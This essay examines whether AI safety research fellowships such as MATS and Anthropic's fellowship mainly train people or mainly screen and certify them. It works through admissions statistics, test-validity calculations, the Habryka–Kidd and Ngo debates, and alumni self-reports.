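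A doctorate takes four to six years, so it is reasonable to doubt that anyone can learn to do research in three months, and many fellows agree that this is too short. In the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, 36 fellows continued into a four-month extension. MATS found in a follow-up that almost all of them had wanted to continue because they were only starting to make progress in the first ten weeks and were far from having publishable results. About three-quarters published their work in some form during the extension, including as blog posts and code.

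Most fellows, however, train for longer than three months. Extensions account for about 60% of the total time that MATS fellows spend in the programme, and in recent cohorts MATS has accepted roughly 80% of those who applied for one.

During the extension in 2024, mentors were less involved, and fellows had more freedom and often solved technical problems by trial and error. Some fellows thought this was a natural way to learn, while others wanted more help. On Nanda's account, fellows need a period like this because they can't find out whether they have learned to make good decisions while a mentor is still making many of them. But with less mentoring, much of what fellows learn in those months may come from being paid to practise full time, which a grant for independent work could also provide.

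Even after the extension, many fellows didn't feel ready for the jobs they wanted. When MATS surveyed 16 of them near the end, at least 60% were worried about their technical readiness or experience. MATS concluded that the programme did not seem to have fully addressed this concern. Some of the worry came from job advertisements asking for three to five years of engineering experience, which no fellowship of this length could provide.

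## The case that fellowships mainly screen and certify

According to the screening view, fellows who doubt their own readiness still get hired because they could already do most of the work when they applied. They lacked someone whose judgement an employer would trust to vouch for them. They may well learn something during the programme, but their careers would look much the same if they hadn't.

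MATS's aims partly fit this account. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the field lost one of its main sources of money. Soon afterwards, a commenter on a list of project ideas published by Kidd recommended selecting people who already had machine learning skill, as MATS was trying to do, over teaching it through engineering courses. The commenter's main reasons were that donors had less to give and that the programmes were using up researchers and staff whom other projects needed. Someone who learned machine learning at a safety bootcamp might also take the skill to a company building more powerful AI.

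Kidd, who became MATS's chief executive in 2026, has since explained why it puts "acceleration over conversion", or speeding people up over recruiting new ones. He wrote that producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors, and that many people drop out on the way. He also wrote that many of the applicants MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. If so, the people it accepts presumably already had the basic skills when they arrived.

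In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters discusses a survey in which 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters concludes that people that keen were probably on their way into the field anyway, so a programme that counts their later careers as its results may be measuring whom it chose.

### How far testing alone can go

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fellowship, and 50 of them are suitable for research jobs in the field. An admission test passes 80% of the suitable people and 10% of the rest. Everyone who passes then takes a second test, which is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

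| Stage | Suitable | Unsuitable | Share suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Passed one test | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Passed both tests | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |

After one test, most of the people left are still unsuitable, because there were so many more of them to begin with. The second test changes that. Each pass multiplies the odds that someone is suitable by the same amount:

odds after a pass = odds before × (0.80 ÷ 0.10)

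The odds go from 1:19 to 8:19 and then to 64:19, which is 77%.

The second test could be the fellowship itself, with the mentor's reference as the result. An employer who could recognise suitable people perfectly would hire 5% of the original applicants, but 77% of those who passed both tests. The programme could then report a 77% placement rate even if it had taught its fellows nothing.

Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent. If the second test repeated the first, everyone would pass it, and the share of suitable people among those who passed would stay at 30%. If the tests partly overlapped, 90% of the suitable people who passed the first might also pass the second, along with 40% of the unsuitable ones, and the share would rise to 49%. MATS mentors choose the fellows they later assess, and a mentor who made a bad choice may be slow to notice. The double-blind review for the MATS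 extension is closer to an independent test, since the reviewers don't know whose work they are reading.

The 5% is also only a guess, and Kidd's description of the people MATS rejects suggests that the true figure is higher. If 30% of applicants were suitable, the suitable share would be 77% among those who passed the first test and 96% among those who passed both. Most of the sorting would then happen at admission, and an employer would learn much less from the mentor's reference. The first test would also reject 60 of the 300 suitable applicants.

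### Does a long work test meet Spence's condition?

In the calculation above, the programme does all the sorting, whereas in Spence's model applicants sort themselves. Less able people find the signal harder to acquire than able people do, so they decide it isn't worth the effort.

A work test of fixed length doesn't seem to meet this condition. Nanda's 12-hour task takes up the same amount of time for everyone. But applicants differ in how likely they are to get anything for it. A rational applicant will take the test if

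p × V > c

where p is the chance of passing, V is what a place is worth to the applicant and c is the cost of the test. With the pass rates above, a suitable person spends 12 ÷ 0.80 = 15 hours per pass on average, and an unsuitable person spends 12 ÷ 0.10 = 120 hours. The test therefore does cost less able people more, by a factor of eight.

The test may still not deter unsuitable applicants. They should give up only if a place is worth less to them than 120 hours of their time, or three working weeks. A paid twelve-week fellowship that could start a career is probably worth more than that to most people who want one. If they valued it at twelve full weeks of work, the test would have to take 48 hours to deter them. Many people also don't know whether they are suitable, and some find out by taking the test.

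A long work test can also deter strong applicants, since a good researcher with a demanding job may find it harder to spare 12 hours than a weaker applicant who is between jobs. So a work test sorts applicants mainly through grading, which makes it screening more than signalling.

Low pay comes closer to a signal in Spence's sense. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, Kidd calls it good mechanism design for safety programmes to pay less than technology internships, even where their technical bar is higher, because giving up salary is a "costly signal" that someone shares the programme's goals. Spence's condition plausibly holds, since accepting a modest stipend is a much smaller sacrifice for someone who would do the fellowship for nothing than for someone who mainly wants money.

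Accepting low pay signals commitment, but it is a poor signal of ability, because the most capable applicants tend to have the best offers elsewhere and so lose the most by accepting. Kidd responded by setting the MATS stipend above what top computer science doctoral students earn but below what Google pays interns. In 2023, MATS cut its rate from $50 an hour to $40 to support more fellows. It then cut the rate to $30 after finding that 85% of alumni would accept that.

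MATS currently pays a stipend of $6,400 a month, or about $37 an hour for a forty-hour week, and also covers housing and meals. Anthropic offered its 2026 fellows in the United States $3,850 a week, or about $96 an hour. Few people would sacrifice much by accepting that rate, so Anthropic has to judge fellows' commitment in some other way.

### When a language model can write the application

Besides making written answers easy to produce, AI tools make them less accurate as a test. Suppose the first test in the example is a set of written answers, and that unsuitable applicants, by using a language model, now pass it 40% of the time instead of 10%. The test still passes 40 of the 50 suitable people, but it also passes 380 unsuitable ones. A pass now raises the chance that someone is suitable from 5% to just under 10%, instead of to 30%.

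If the second test still works as before, 32 suitable and 38 unsuitable people will pass both, so the share of suitable people among those who pass falls from 77% to 46%. The programme would need a third test of the old quality to make up for this, which would raise the share to 87%. It would also have to put about three times as many people through the second test, which is the most demanding one to run if it takes up a mentor's time.

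AI models can also reduce the work that deters unsuitable people from applying. If a model cuts a 12-hour task to three hours and raises an unsuitable person's chance of passing from 10% to 40%, the average work per pass drops from 120 hours to 7.5, which would deter hardly anyone.

These rates are invented, but MATS has seen something similar. People its graders caught cheating with AI on the research-taste test scored as well as the top honest group. Kidd says many MATS applicants have also got the maximum score on two standard tests, one of coding and one of general aptitude, so neither can distinguish the strongest applicants from other strong ones.

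As language models improve, a mentor's account of how a fellow worked should become more informative relative to the fellow's publications. The models make it easier to produce a finished paper. But a mentor who meets a fellow every week can ask why they dropped one experiment and ran another, and a fellow who left the thinking to a model will often struggle to answer.

### Fellowships as job trials

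Lab-run fellowships screen most directly, because the people observing the fellows work for a possible employer. In its call for fellows starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic promised no job offers but said that strong performance "may indicate that a Fellow would be a good fit" at the company. It also listed interest in a full-time role at Anthropic among the signs that someone should apply, which suggests that the program was not meant only for training. More than 40% of earlier fellows had received an offer.

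Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship first go through reference checks, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. Those accepted work full time for four months, or almost 700 hours, on a project led by Anthropic researchers. That is more than fifty times as long as Nanda's 12-hour task, and it lets mentors see things that no short test can measure, such as whether someone keeps going after a month of bad results or tells colleagues when they are stuck.

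The fellowship is still an incomplete trial, because fellows mostly use open models and public tools. Their mentors learn a lot about how they do research but less about how they would cope with the company's own code. Employers elsewhere seem to care about this. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS Research recommended that training programmes give people access to production codebases, the large working systems that companies run. This would teach fellows to work in such codebases and also let employers see whether they already could.

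Anthropic describes the fellowship as more than a trial. In the same call, it says it aims to accelerate safety research and "foster research talent", and it invites promising people regardless of previous experience. Fellows probably do improve in four months of full-time research, but a job offer at the end can't show how much.

Independent programmes have to tell employers who weren't there what they learned about fellows. A reference does this badly if the employer doesn't know the mentor, because mentors may differ in how readily they praise fellows. MATS Research also recommended standardised mentor evaluations, which would make fellows easier to compare. If fellowships mainly screen researchers, this would improve the main thing they produce, whereas if they mainly train them, it would be a minor administrative improvement.

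Standard forms wouldn't remove every reason to exaggerate. Mentors like to see their fellows do well, and programmes report placements to their funders. Employers would have to check the ratings against how fellows later performed, and discount ratings from mentors who had been too generous.

### Habryka's objection: people learn to pass

If fellowships mainly screen people, their value depends on how well they screen, and critics argue that the screening is getting worse. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, argued about this with Kidd on the forum in late 2025.

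Habryka first argued that as more people try to enter a field and are turned away, some will come to see the selectors as opponents who are keeping them from resources they deserve, and will work out how to look like the people who are chosen. Every way of judging applicants then becomes less reliable. He compared this to what economists call a market for lemons, where buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and end up trusting no seller.

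Years earlier, staff planning a machine learning bootcamp at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative had worried about a milder version of this problem. They expected some people to fake an interest in AI safety to get free training. They planned to require an introductory course and references, though a determined applicant could presumably manage both.

Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar with every cohort and that he didn't feel much pressure from rejected applicants to lower it, though he conceded that such pressure might come with time. This answers only part of the objection, because people who are gaming a test expect to meet the existing standard and have no reason to ask for a lower one.

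Habryka also argued that selection drifts towards what large employers want. The organisations hiring machine learning researchers have the most money and the most sought-after jobs, so a programme that serves as a hiring pipeline will be under pressure to supply them. It will produce plenty of people who can carry out a research plan and few who could decide what an organisation should work on. He thought the quality of the median MATS fellow had been falling for several cohorts, and said that by the end of the programme half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence.

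Kidd said this last claim didn't match his experience, but he accepted much of the rest as a description. More MATS mentors now care mainly about how well fellows carry out research. He called this "a feature, not a bug", because many good technical mentors think people can pick up strategy and research taste on the job. MATS had repeatedly tried workshops and reading groups on strategy, but few fellows engaged with them. He also expected demand to shift back towards strategic thinkers as AI takes over more of the experimental work.

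They therefore disagreed more about whom MATS should select than about whom it does select. This affects how to interpret the rising mentor ratings that Kidd had cited as a sign that fellows were getting better. Habryka suspected that the ratings rose because more of the mentors wanted only machine learning skill, and Kidd said Habryka was basically right. Ratings from the same mentors over several years would be more informative, because their standards would be less likely to have changed.

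One person who took part in both cohort 4.0 and cohort 8.0 said that some fellows in the later cohort seemed never to have thought about the danger, but most were very concerned. This person guessed that quality had gone down slightly, and said the earlier cohort had more very impressive people but also more very weak ones.

If that is right, better screening could raise a cohort's average ability while reducing its share of exceptional researchers. Suppose research ability in an early cohort follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that only people above 2 do exceptional work. About 2.3% of the cohort would qualify. If a later cohort has a higher average, 0.3, but a standard deviation of 0.7, the figure falls to about 0.8%. The first cohort would be better for a field that depends on a few exceptional people. Nobody has measured whether MATS cohorts have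 changed in this way, and one former fellow's impression is weak evidence.

Habryka has also questioned who certifies the mentors. MATS chooses them with help from a panel of advisers whose names it keeps private, so an employer who relies on a MATS reference is trusting both a mentor and a panel the employer can't identify. MATS published overall statistics about the panel, but Habryka said they did little to help him check the panel and mentors for himself. Kidd answered that advisers, like anonymous journal reviewers, give more honest ratings when they don't fear a backlash. Kidd added that MATS would look into publishing the advisers' names without their ratings.

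### Ngo's objection: careers reward legible work

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who has mentored at MATS, worries more about what fellows do in the program than about who gets in. Most of the projects he saw at a recent MATS poster session struck him as shallow. He granted that nobody can finish deep scientific work in three months, but few of the projects seemed to him like steps toward it.

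Ngo blamed the incentives. Even if a mentor wants fellows to spend their time thinking, the fellows' careers will benefit most from projects whose value outsiders can see quickly. Ngo contrasted this with his own internship in 2017, when he mostly sat and thought about AI safety for three months. He produced some blog posts and nothing that would have impressed a stranger, but he believes the internship pushed him to think more deeply afterwards. For his latest group of MATS fellows, he picked people who seemed happy to work that way.

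If a fellow's main task is to show employers what she can do, as the screening view holds, she should choose a project that shows it by the end of the programme, even if a harder one would teach her more. A critic illustrates this problem with two researchers, Alice and Bob, in an example to which Kidd has responded. Alice spends a few months on a hard theoretical problem about getting AI systems to reveal what they know. She comes to understand why it is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves into technical governance. Bob spends the same months on a more popular approach and has some toy results to show. He has the better application, even though Alice may have learned more.

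Kidd replied to that criticism that new research directions often come from working on old ones, so Bob's results may lead to one. He agreed that the field shouldn't devote all its resources to developing existing ideas. He has also said that new researchers ideally wouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and that he would like some of them to have one or two years of unconditional funding. As a private grantmaker, he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a fellowship that mainly supports basic research with a low chance of success. When someone raised the competition for MATS extensions in the exchange with Habryka, Kidd pointed out that most fellows now get one, so the pressure may not be that large.

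A funded extension gives fellows more time before they have to impress anyone, but most will still need a job or a grant at the end, and the people deciding will want to see results. Longer funding seems a better answer to Ngo than a high extension rate, but it is expensive, and a funder who can't yet see any results has to rely even more on having chosen the right person.

### What sorting is worth

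Screening also has a downside for the people it rejects. In the worked example, 18 of the 50 suitable applicants fail one of the two tests. Kidd has pointed out that people rejected by Harvard or Google can usually go to another good university or company. He isn't sure this is true in AI safety, which he estimated has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. If employers come to expect a well-known fellowship on a CV, a capable person who narrowly missed out may look worse to them than if the fellowship had never existed.

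Even so, a programme that taught nothing could be well worth running. To find ten suitable researchers, an employer choosing at random from the original 1,000 applicants would have to try out about 200 people, compared with about 13 if it chose from those who had passed both tests. The field has few experienced supervisors, and this would free a great deal of their time for research. Some of those hired would be people like the physicist with no contacts in the field, whose application an employer might otherwise never have read to the end.

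## Do admission tests predict who does good research?

In that example, each test passed 80% of suitable people and 10% of the rest. If real admission tests are much less accurate, good selection can't be the main reason alumni succeed, and the argument that fellowships mainly screen researchers is much weaker.

The unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions data compares what applicants submitted with how they later did as fellows. In one part, *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, someone called Sanyu re-graded older applications. MATS's staff page lists Sanyu Rajakumar as running the application process, which is another sign that the analysis is internal MATS work.

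### Test scores and mentor ratings

MATS mentors rate fellows on skill in their research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the programme's mission. The average of these ratings, on a scale of roughly one to ten, is the main measure of how well a fellow did.

The simplest comparison uses the CodeSignal coding test, which stayed the same in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0. The table shows how well it predicted admission and ratings. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored above a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship.

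| Cohort | Applicants with scores | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

High scorers were more likely to get in, probably in part because reviewers looked at the scores. But among those admitted, high scorers did not get better ratings. The MATS analysis calls this the "CodeSignal paradox". With about 70 fellows per cohort, each cohort's correlation between scores and ratings has a margin of error of about 0.24. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.05.

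Other parts of the application did better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines coding scores with education and counts of each applicant's skills. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 it adds reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. Together these features explained 8% of the variation in ratings among 57 fellows in cohort 7.0, 34% among 67 fellows in 8.0, and 26% among 55 in 9.0. (The accompanying text puts all three below 25%, which is wrong for two of them.)

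These percentages are too high because the model was tested on the same fellows used to fit it. It seems to have had five features for cohort 7.0 and nine for the later ones. With samples this small, that many random features would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation in the three cohorts, in order. The standard correction for this leaves roughly zero, 23% and 12%.

Much of the remaining predictive power seems to come from human judgement. The reviewers' four scores alone explained 16% of the variation among 86 fellows in cohort 8.0 and 18% among 59 in cohort 9.0, or about 12% in each after correction. The corrected figure is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35, which is respectable among people who had already passed a competitive selection. A language model's counts of the skills on each CV explained only 5% and 6%, or about 1% after correction. MATS's newer grading system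 does much more than count skills, so this result covers only its crudest part.

References added little to the prediction. According to *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the 32 fellows in cohort 9.0 with a reference from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65, and the 54 without one averaged 7.31. Knowing whether a fellow had such a reference didn't improve the prediction once the model included the reviewers' scores. Fellows with a reference from a machine learning academic had lower ratings than the rest, 7.18 against 7.67.

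### Other measures of success

Nobody could yet compare the 2026 composite score with mentor ratings, because cohort 10.0 had only just begun. But the Megastream's take-home exercise, which 87 applicants completed, provides an independent check. The correlation between composite scores and exercise scores was +0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to +0.26. The coding test had a slightly higher correlation with exercise scores, +0.15, but MATS could not distinguish that from zero either.

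The composite did predict which applicants the streams wanted. Among all 1,683 empirical applicants, its AUC for predicting whether a stream would rank an applicant was 0.82. Much of this is circular, since MATS used the composite to decide which applicants most streams would see. Among the 791 applicants who reached the streams, MATS found an AUC of 0.68.

Among the 393 people who took the MATS test of research taste, it predicted who would get a ranking about as well as the composite did (an AUC of 0.63 against 0.62). The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so using both should predict rankings better than either alone. People with the top grade on the taste test were about four times as likely to get a ranking as people with the lowest. But a ranking is another admissions decision, made by people who may have seen the test results. The coding test also predicted admissions decisions,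 but it did not predict the later ratings.

Publications are closer to what a funder cares about. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for predicting whether a fellow went on to publish, which would be useful if they held up. But they come from groups of only 42, 26, 21 and 87 fellows, and the model was again tested on the same people used to build it. For the group of 21, the 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.97. The group of 87 had had only about six months to publish, and 13 had done so.

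In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the best predictor of publishing was the reviewers' score for the applicant's existing publications. This fits the screening view, since people who had already published research tended to keep publishing. The fellowship may still train people, because it could help experienced and inexperienced researchers equally and leave the experienced ones ahead.

### Why a good test can look useless

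The coding test may measure something relevant to research even if its scores correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings. Mentors rate only the people who got in, and the correlation between scores and performance becomes weaker when only high scorers are observed, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.5 with research performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the top 5% on that test. If both follow a bell curve, the correlation among the people admitted is

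r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of test scores among those admitted as a fraction of the spread among all applicants. For the top 5%, u is about 0.37, so

r′ = 0.5 × 0.37 ÷ √(1 − 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.14) ≈ 0.21

With 70 fellows, a correlation of 0.21 has a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.42, which includes zero. The programme would need about 175 fellows to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most single cohorts would therefore show no statistically significant correlation, even if the test selected fellows well.

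Tests can look less predictive when researchers study only people with a narrow range of scores. Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, criticised a paper that concluded that the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, doesn't predict who finishes a physics doctorate. He cited a psychology programme that did not use the GRE for admission. Its students' scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.70 with their later performance in statistics, assessment and research methods, but much more weakly in a subset with a narrower range of scores. On a Swedish driving test, the correlation between two parts fell by more than half when researchers looked only at people who had passed the first part.

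Range restriction probably isn't enough to explain the CodeSignal results. MATS did not simply admit the top 5% on the coding test. An AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 means the scores of admitted and rejected applicants overlapped a lot, so the range should have narrowed less than in the example. The pooled correlation was also −0.09, with an upper limit of 0.05, so even a correlation of 0.21 among fellows looks unlikely.

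Admitting people on several criteria at once can lower the correlation even further. A weak coder needs another strength to get in, such as an excellent research record, while a brilliant coder can get in with a weaker record. Coding skill and research experience will then be negatively correlated among fellows, even if they were unrelated among applicants. Weissman gives the example of the decathlon. People who are good at the long jump tend to be good at running too, but the two are strongly negatively correlated among Olympic decathletes, because an athlete who is mediocre at one must be superb at others to qualify.

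Weissman also calculates that if a programme gives equal weight to two unrelated criteria and admits everyone whose total is above average, the correlation between the two criteria among those admitted is −0.47. If it admits only the top 5%, the same method gives −0.76.

This can make a useful test look useless. Suppose coding has a correlation of 0.3 with research performance, research experience has a correlation of 0.5, and the two are unrelated among applicants. If a programme weights them equally and admits the top 5%, the correlation between coding and performance among its fellows will be about −0.07, close to what MATS found. Yet the coding test still improves selection. Fellows will on average perform 1.17 standard deviations better than the average applicant would have, compared with 1.03 if the programme had selected on experience alone.

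The detailed ratings are consistent with this. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings for alignment with the mission (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), while the correlations with research execution were close to zero. Strong coders may have been admitted with less commitment to AI safety than other fellows needed, which is part of Habryka's complaint. But strong coders might instead care less about safety across the whole applicant pool, and we can't tell which is true from ratings of fellows alone.

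The MATS analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, and the data better support giving it less weight. In the example, the correlation among fellows fell below zero because the programme weighted coding as heavily as experience when coding should have counted for less. With the best possible weights, the correlation would have stayed slightly positive.

### What the ratings measure

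Mentor ratings are also a flawed measure of research ability. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single "overall quality" factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, depending on the cohort, compared with 25% if the ratings were unrelated. Some fellows may be better at everything, but a good general impression can also raise every specific score (the halo effect). For example, a mentor who enjoys working with someone may overrate how much they know about AI safety.

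Different mentors also rate different fellows, and one might give a seven to work that another would give an eight. This noise weakens correlations further. If only half the variation in ratings reflected real differences in performance, the correlation of 0.21 in the example would fall to 0.15, and detecting it would take about 350 fellows.

Mentors' ratings of fellows barely correlate with MATS's other measures. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares the ratings with reviewers' grades for fellows' research plans and reports correlations of +0.23 in cohort 7.0, +0.11 in 8.0 and +0.06 in 9.0. The grades also had almost no relationship with whether fellows later published. Writing a good plan, impressing a mentor and publishing a paper may be different skills, or some of these measures may be mostly noise. In either case, no admission test could predict all three well.

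These problems also affect the argument about whether fellows are getting better. Kidd said in late 2025 that mentor ratings had consistently risen. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the averages:

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

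When Kidd wrote, cohort 8.0 was the latest to have finished, and its average rating was slightly below that of 6.0, so ratings had been flat over the three most recent cohorts. He may have been thinking of earlier cohorts, or of technical skill alone. Cohort 9.0 then did better, with a clear increase in the share of fellows rated 8 or higher. The analysis still describes the ratings as "remarkably stable", which fits cohorts 6.0 to 8.0 better than 9.0. One better cohort is weak evidence of a trend, especially since MATS has measured quality in different ways over the years.

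The average rating could stay near 7 even as the quality of fellows rose, if mentors judge fellows against others they have recently supervised. The ratings therefore give Kidd little support against Habryka, but they don't show that Habryka was right about a decline either.

### Can experienced people spot talent?

Senior researchers might recognise promise that no standard test can measure. LawrenceC (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, published data on this from an anonymous senior AI safety researcher. The researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety, then rated out of ten how promising each person had seemed when they met and how promising each seemed at the time of the rating.

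The average rating rose by only 0.05. But the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is a lot when most ratings were between 5 and 8. If the ratings themselves had a standard deviation of about 1.2 on both occasions, the correlation between the first impression and the later judgement was only about 0.35. The two people the researcher later found most promising had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". People who made the best first impressions usually stayed promising or slipped a little.

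The researcher had to guess the earlier ratings from memory. Knowing how people turned out probably made the guesses match the outcomes better than the real first impressions did, so the true correlation may be lower. But these impressions came from single meetings, and programme staff who watch someone work for two weeks should make better predictions.

Beth Barnes, who led a project on evaluating AI models at the Alignment Research Center, told LawrenceC that hiring decisions felt very uncertain even after extended work trials. Barnes cared most about how quickly candidates would improve, which is harder to judge than their current ability. Their performance also seemed to depend on whether they worked from the office and how much attention Barnes gave them. A mentor's reference may have the same weakness, since it partly reflects how good the mentor was.

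Barnes thought she had probably scored below the normal admission threshold on a machine learning bootcamp's coding test, but during the course she found that she wasn't especially slow. Stories like this come from people who went on to succeed, so they show that test results are sometimes wrong but not how often.

Student groups have run similar checks on a different kind of fellowship, an unpaid discussion course on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. At Yale, organisers compared applicants' interview scores with how involved they later became in the group. Across four cohorts, the correlations were −0.23, +0.10, +0.01 and −0.07. The organisers decided to stop being selective where they had room for more fellows. But each cohort had at most 17 fellows, and the 95% interval for the second correlation ran from −0.37 to +0.69, so interviews that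 do predict involvement could easily have produced these results. Range restriction is a weaker explanation for the low correlations here, since in some terms Yale admitted most of the people it interviewed.

Organisers at the London School of Economics (LSE) seemed to find the opposite. In their single cohort, people whose total application score was one standard deviation higher performed about 0.6 standard deviations better overall. Nearly all the useful information came from a group interview, while written evidence of altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment did not predict overall performance.

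The two results conflict less than they seem to. LSE's measure of performance included how well fellows contributed to discussions, and its interview was a group discussion. The facilitators who rated the fellows had also seen many of them at the interview, so first impressions may have influenced the ratings. When LSE compared total application scores with involvement in the group, which is closer to what Yale measured, it also found no relationship. An admission test seems to work best when it closely resembles the activity it is meant to predict. This favours Nanda's research sprint over a 90-minute coding test, although neither he nor MATS has published data comparing sprint results with later research.

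### Ruling people out and ranking them

A better study would also follow the people a programme rejected. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) came close to doing this for economics. It used 6,320 applications to one leading doctoral programme and traced the 2,456 people who applied between 2013 and 2015 to their later jobs, including those who studied elsewhere. This avoids much of the range restriction in the MATS data.

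Both test scores and referees' opinions predicted who became an assistant professor at a top-ten department. Applicants who scored one standard deviation higher on either measure had about 80% to 90% higher odds of getting such a job, holding the other measure fixed. Referees often disagreed widely about the same applicant, but their combined opinion still helped predict who got these jobs. Part of the link may exist because high scores got people into better doctoral programmes, which then helped them get jobs. After Bai and colleagues accounted for which programme people attended, referees' opinions still predicted top-ten jobs, but test scores no longer clearly did.

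The test was most informative at the lower end. Nobody below the 85th percentile on the quantitative GRE got a top-ten job. Above that level, higher scores didn't steadily improve people's chances, which were best between the 90th and 94th percentiles. Only 52 people got top-ten jobs, so the exact pattern among high scorers could be random.

Grant reviews show the same thing on a much larger scale. An earlier analysis of more than 130,000 US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants found that those with better review scores led to more publications and citations. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) examined only the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20 percentiles, the range reviewers now have to choose from. Within that group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. The AUC for predicting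 which grants would get more citations than the median was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no cited work.

Strong candidates are harder to rank partly because they differ less from one another. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.5 with research performance. An applicant at the 99th percentile on the test will outperform one at the 20th percentile about 90% of the time, but will outperform one at the 95th percentile only 61% of the time. A programme that accepts about one applicant in twenty makes many of its hardest decisions between applicants as close as the 95th and 99th percentiles.

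MATS's own figures fit this pattern, although they measure which applicants streams wanted, not how good the research was. Among the empirical applicants who reached the streams in 2026, streams ranked 3 of the 55 from the bottom fifth on the composite and 97 of the 337 from the top fifth. A low score was a fairly reliable sign that no stream would want the applicant, but seven in ten of the top fifth also went unranked. Streams also differ in what they look for. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports a typical correlation of about 0.20 between the composite and a stream's own ranking, with some streams above 0.5 and others below zero.

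Evidence from economics and grant reviews supports the analysis's recommendation to use the composite mainly as a minimum standard. MATS can probably exclude most people who would struggle with research, but it is much less able to identify the best 126 among several hundred capable applicants. Many of the people it narrowly rejects are therefore probably as good as those it admits, which makes them a useful comparison group for measuring what the programme adds.

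## Would fellows have entered the field without a fellowship?

A programme could estimate how many of its fellows would have entered the field anyway by checking how many narrowly rejected applicants did. When Thomas-Walters checked 17 AI safety programmes in 2026, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship, none had published such a comparison, results for a matched comparison group, or a randomised trial. Programmes that discussed their counterfactual value had asked their own participants about it.

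Most also left out details that readers need to interpret their surveys. Only two of the 17 gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims about outcomes, and none had chosen its measure of success before a cohort began. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but Thomas-Walters found this figure only in recruitment posts, with no report to explain it.

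Funders may know more than the public does. In reply to the audit, Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had conducted several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never shared them. One critic answered that a grantmaker tries to choose the best available grants, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. Funders also depend partly on what programmes record. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), which describes a funding round for career programmes across many causes, reports that applicants vary widely in how they monitor their outcomes. The grantmaker is considering a project to set clearer standards.

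### What alumni say

The best-documented self-reports come from the 2024 MATS alumni survey, which 72 people answered (a 46% response rate). Of these, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, 14% said MATS had sped it up by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six months.

The 78% combines two different answers, so someone who thinks there was a small chance that their publication depended on MATS counts the same as someone who is nearly sure. The figure may also cover fewer than 72 people, since only 68% of respondents (about 49) had published any alignment research. It also concerns only publications, most commonly LessWrong posts, and a fellow who would not have written a particular post without MATS might still have ended up in the same job.

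Alumni can be more convincing about specific events. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, which he leads and which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland said that something like the research agenda at Timaeus, another new organisation, would probably have come about anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. Founders know where they met their colleagues and what they had planned to do before MATS, but they have to guess what they would have done without it. MATS also has good reason to quote the founders who give it the most credit.

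A few survey respondents were less positive. One said MATS had left them feeling out of place in the field and had slowed their involvement. Another said they would probably not have gone into technical research without it, and wasn't sure that this was a good thing. People with such experiences may be less likely to answer an alumni survey, so the survey may undercount them.

We can learn little from the placement rate in the 2025 alumni survey because alumni chose whether to respond. About 95% of the 106 alumni in the unsigned analysis's table reported working for an AI safety organisation. The table from MATS also lists about 81% at a frontier AI company, so either the two categories overlap heavily or the responses were coded incorrectly.

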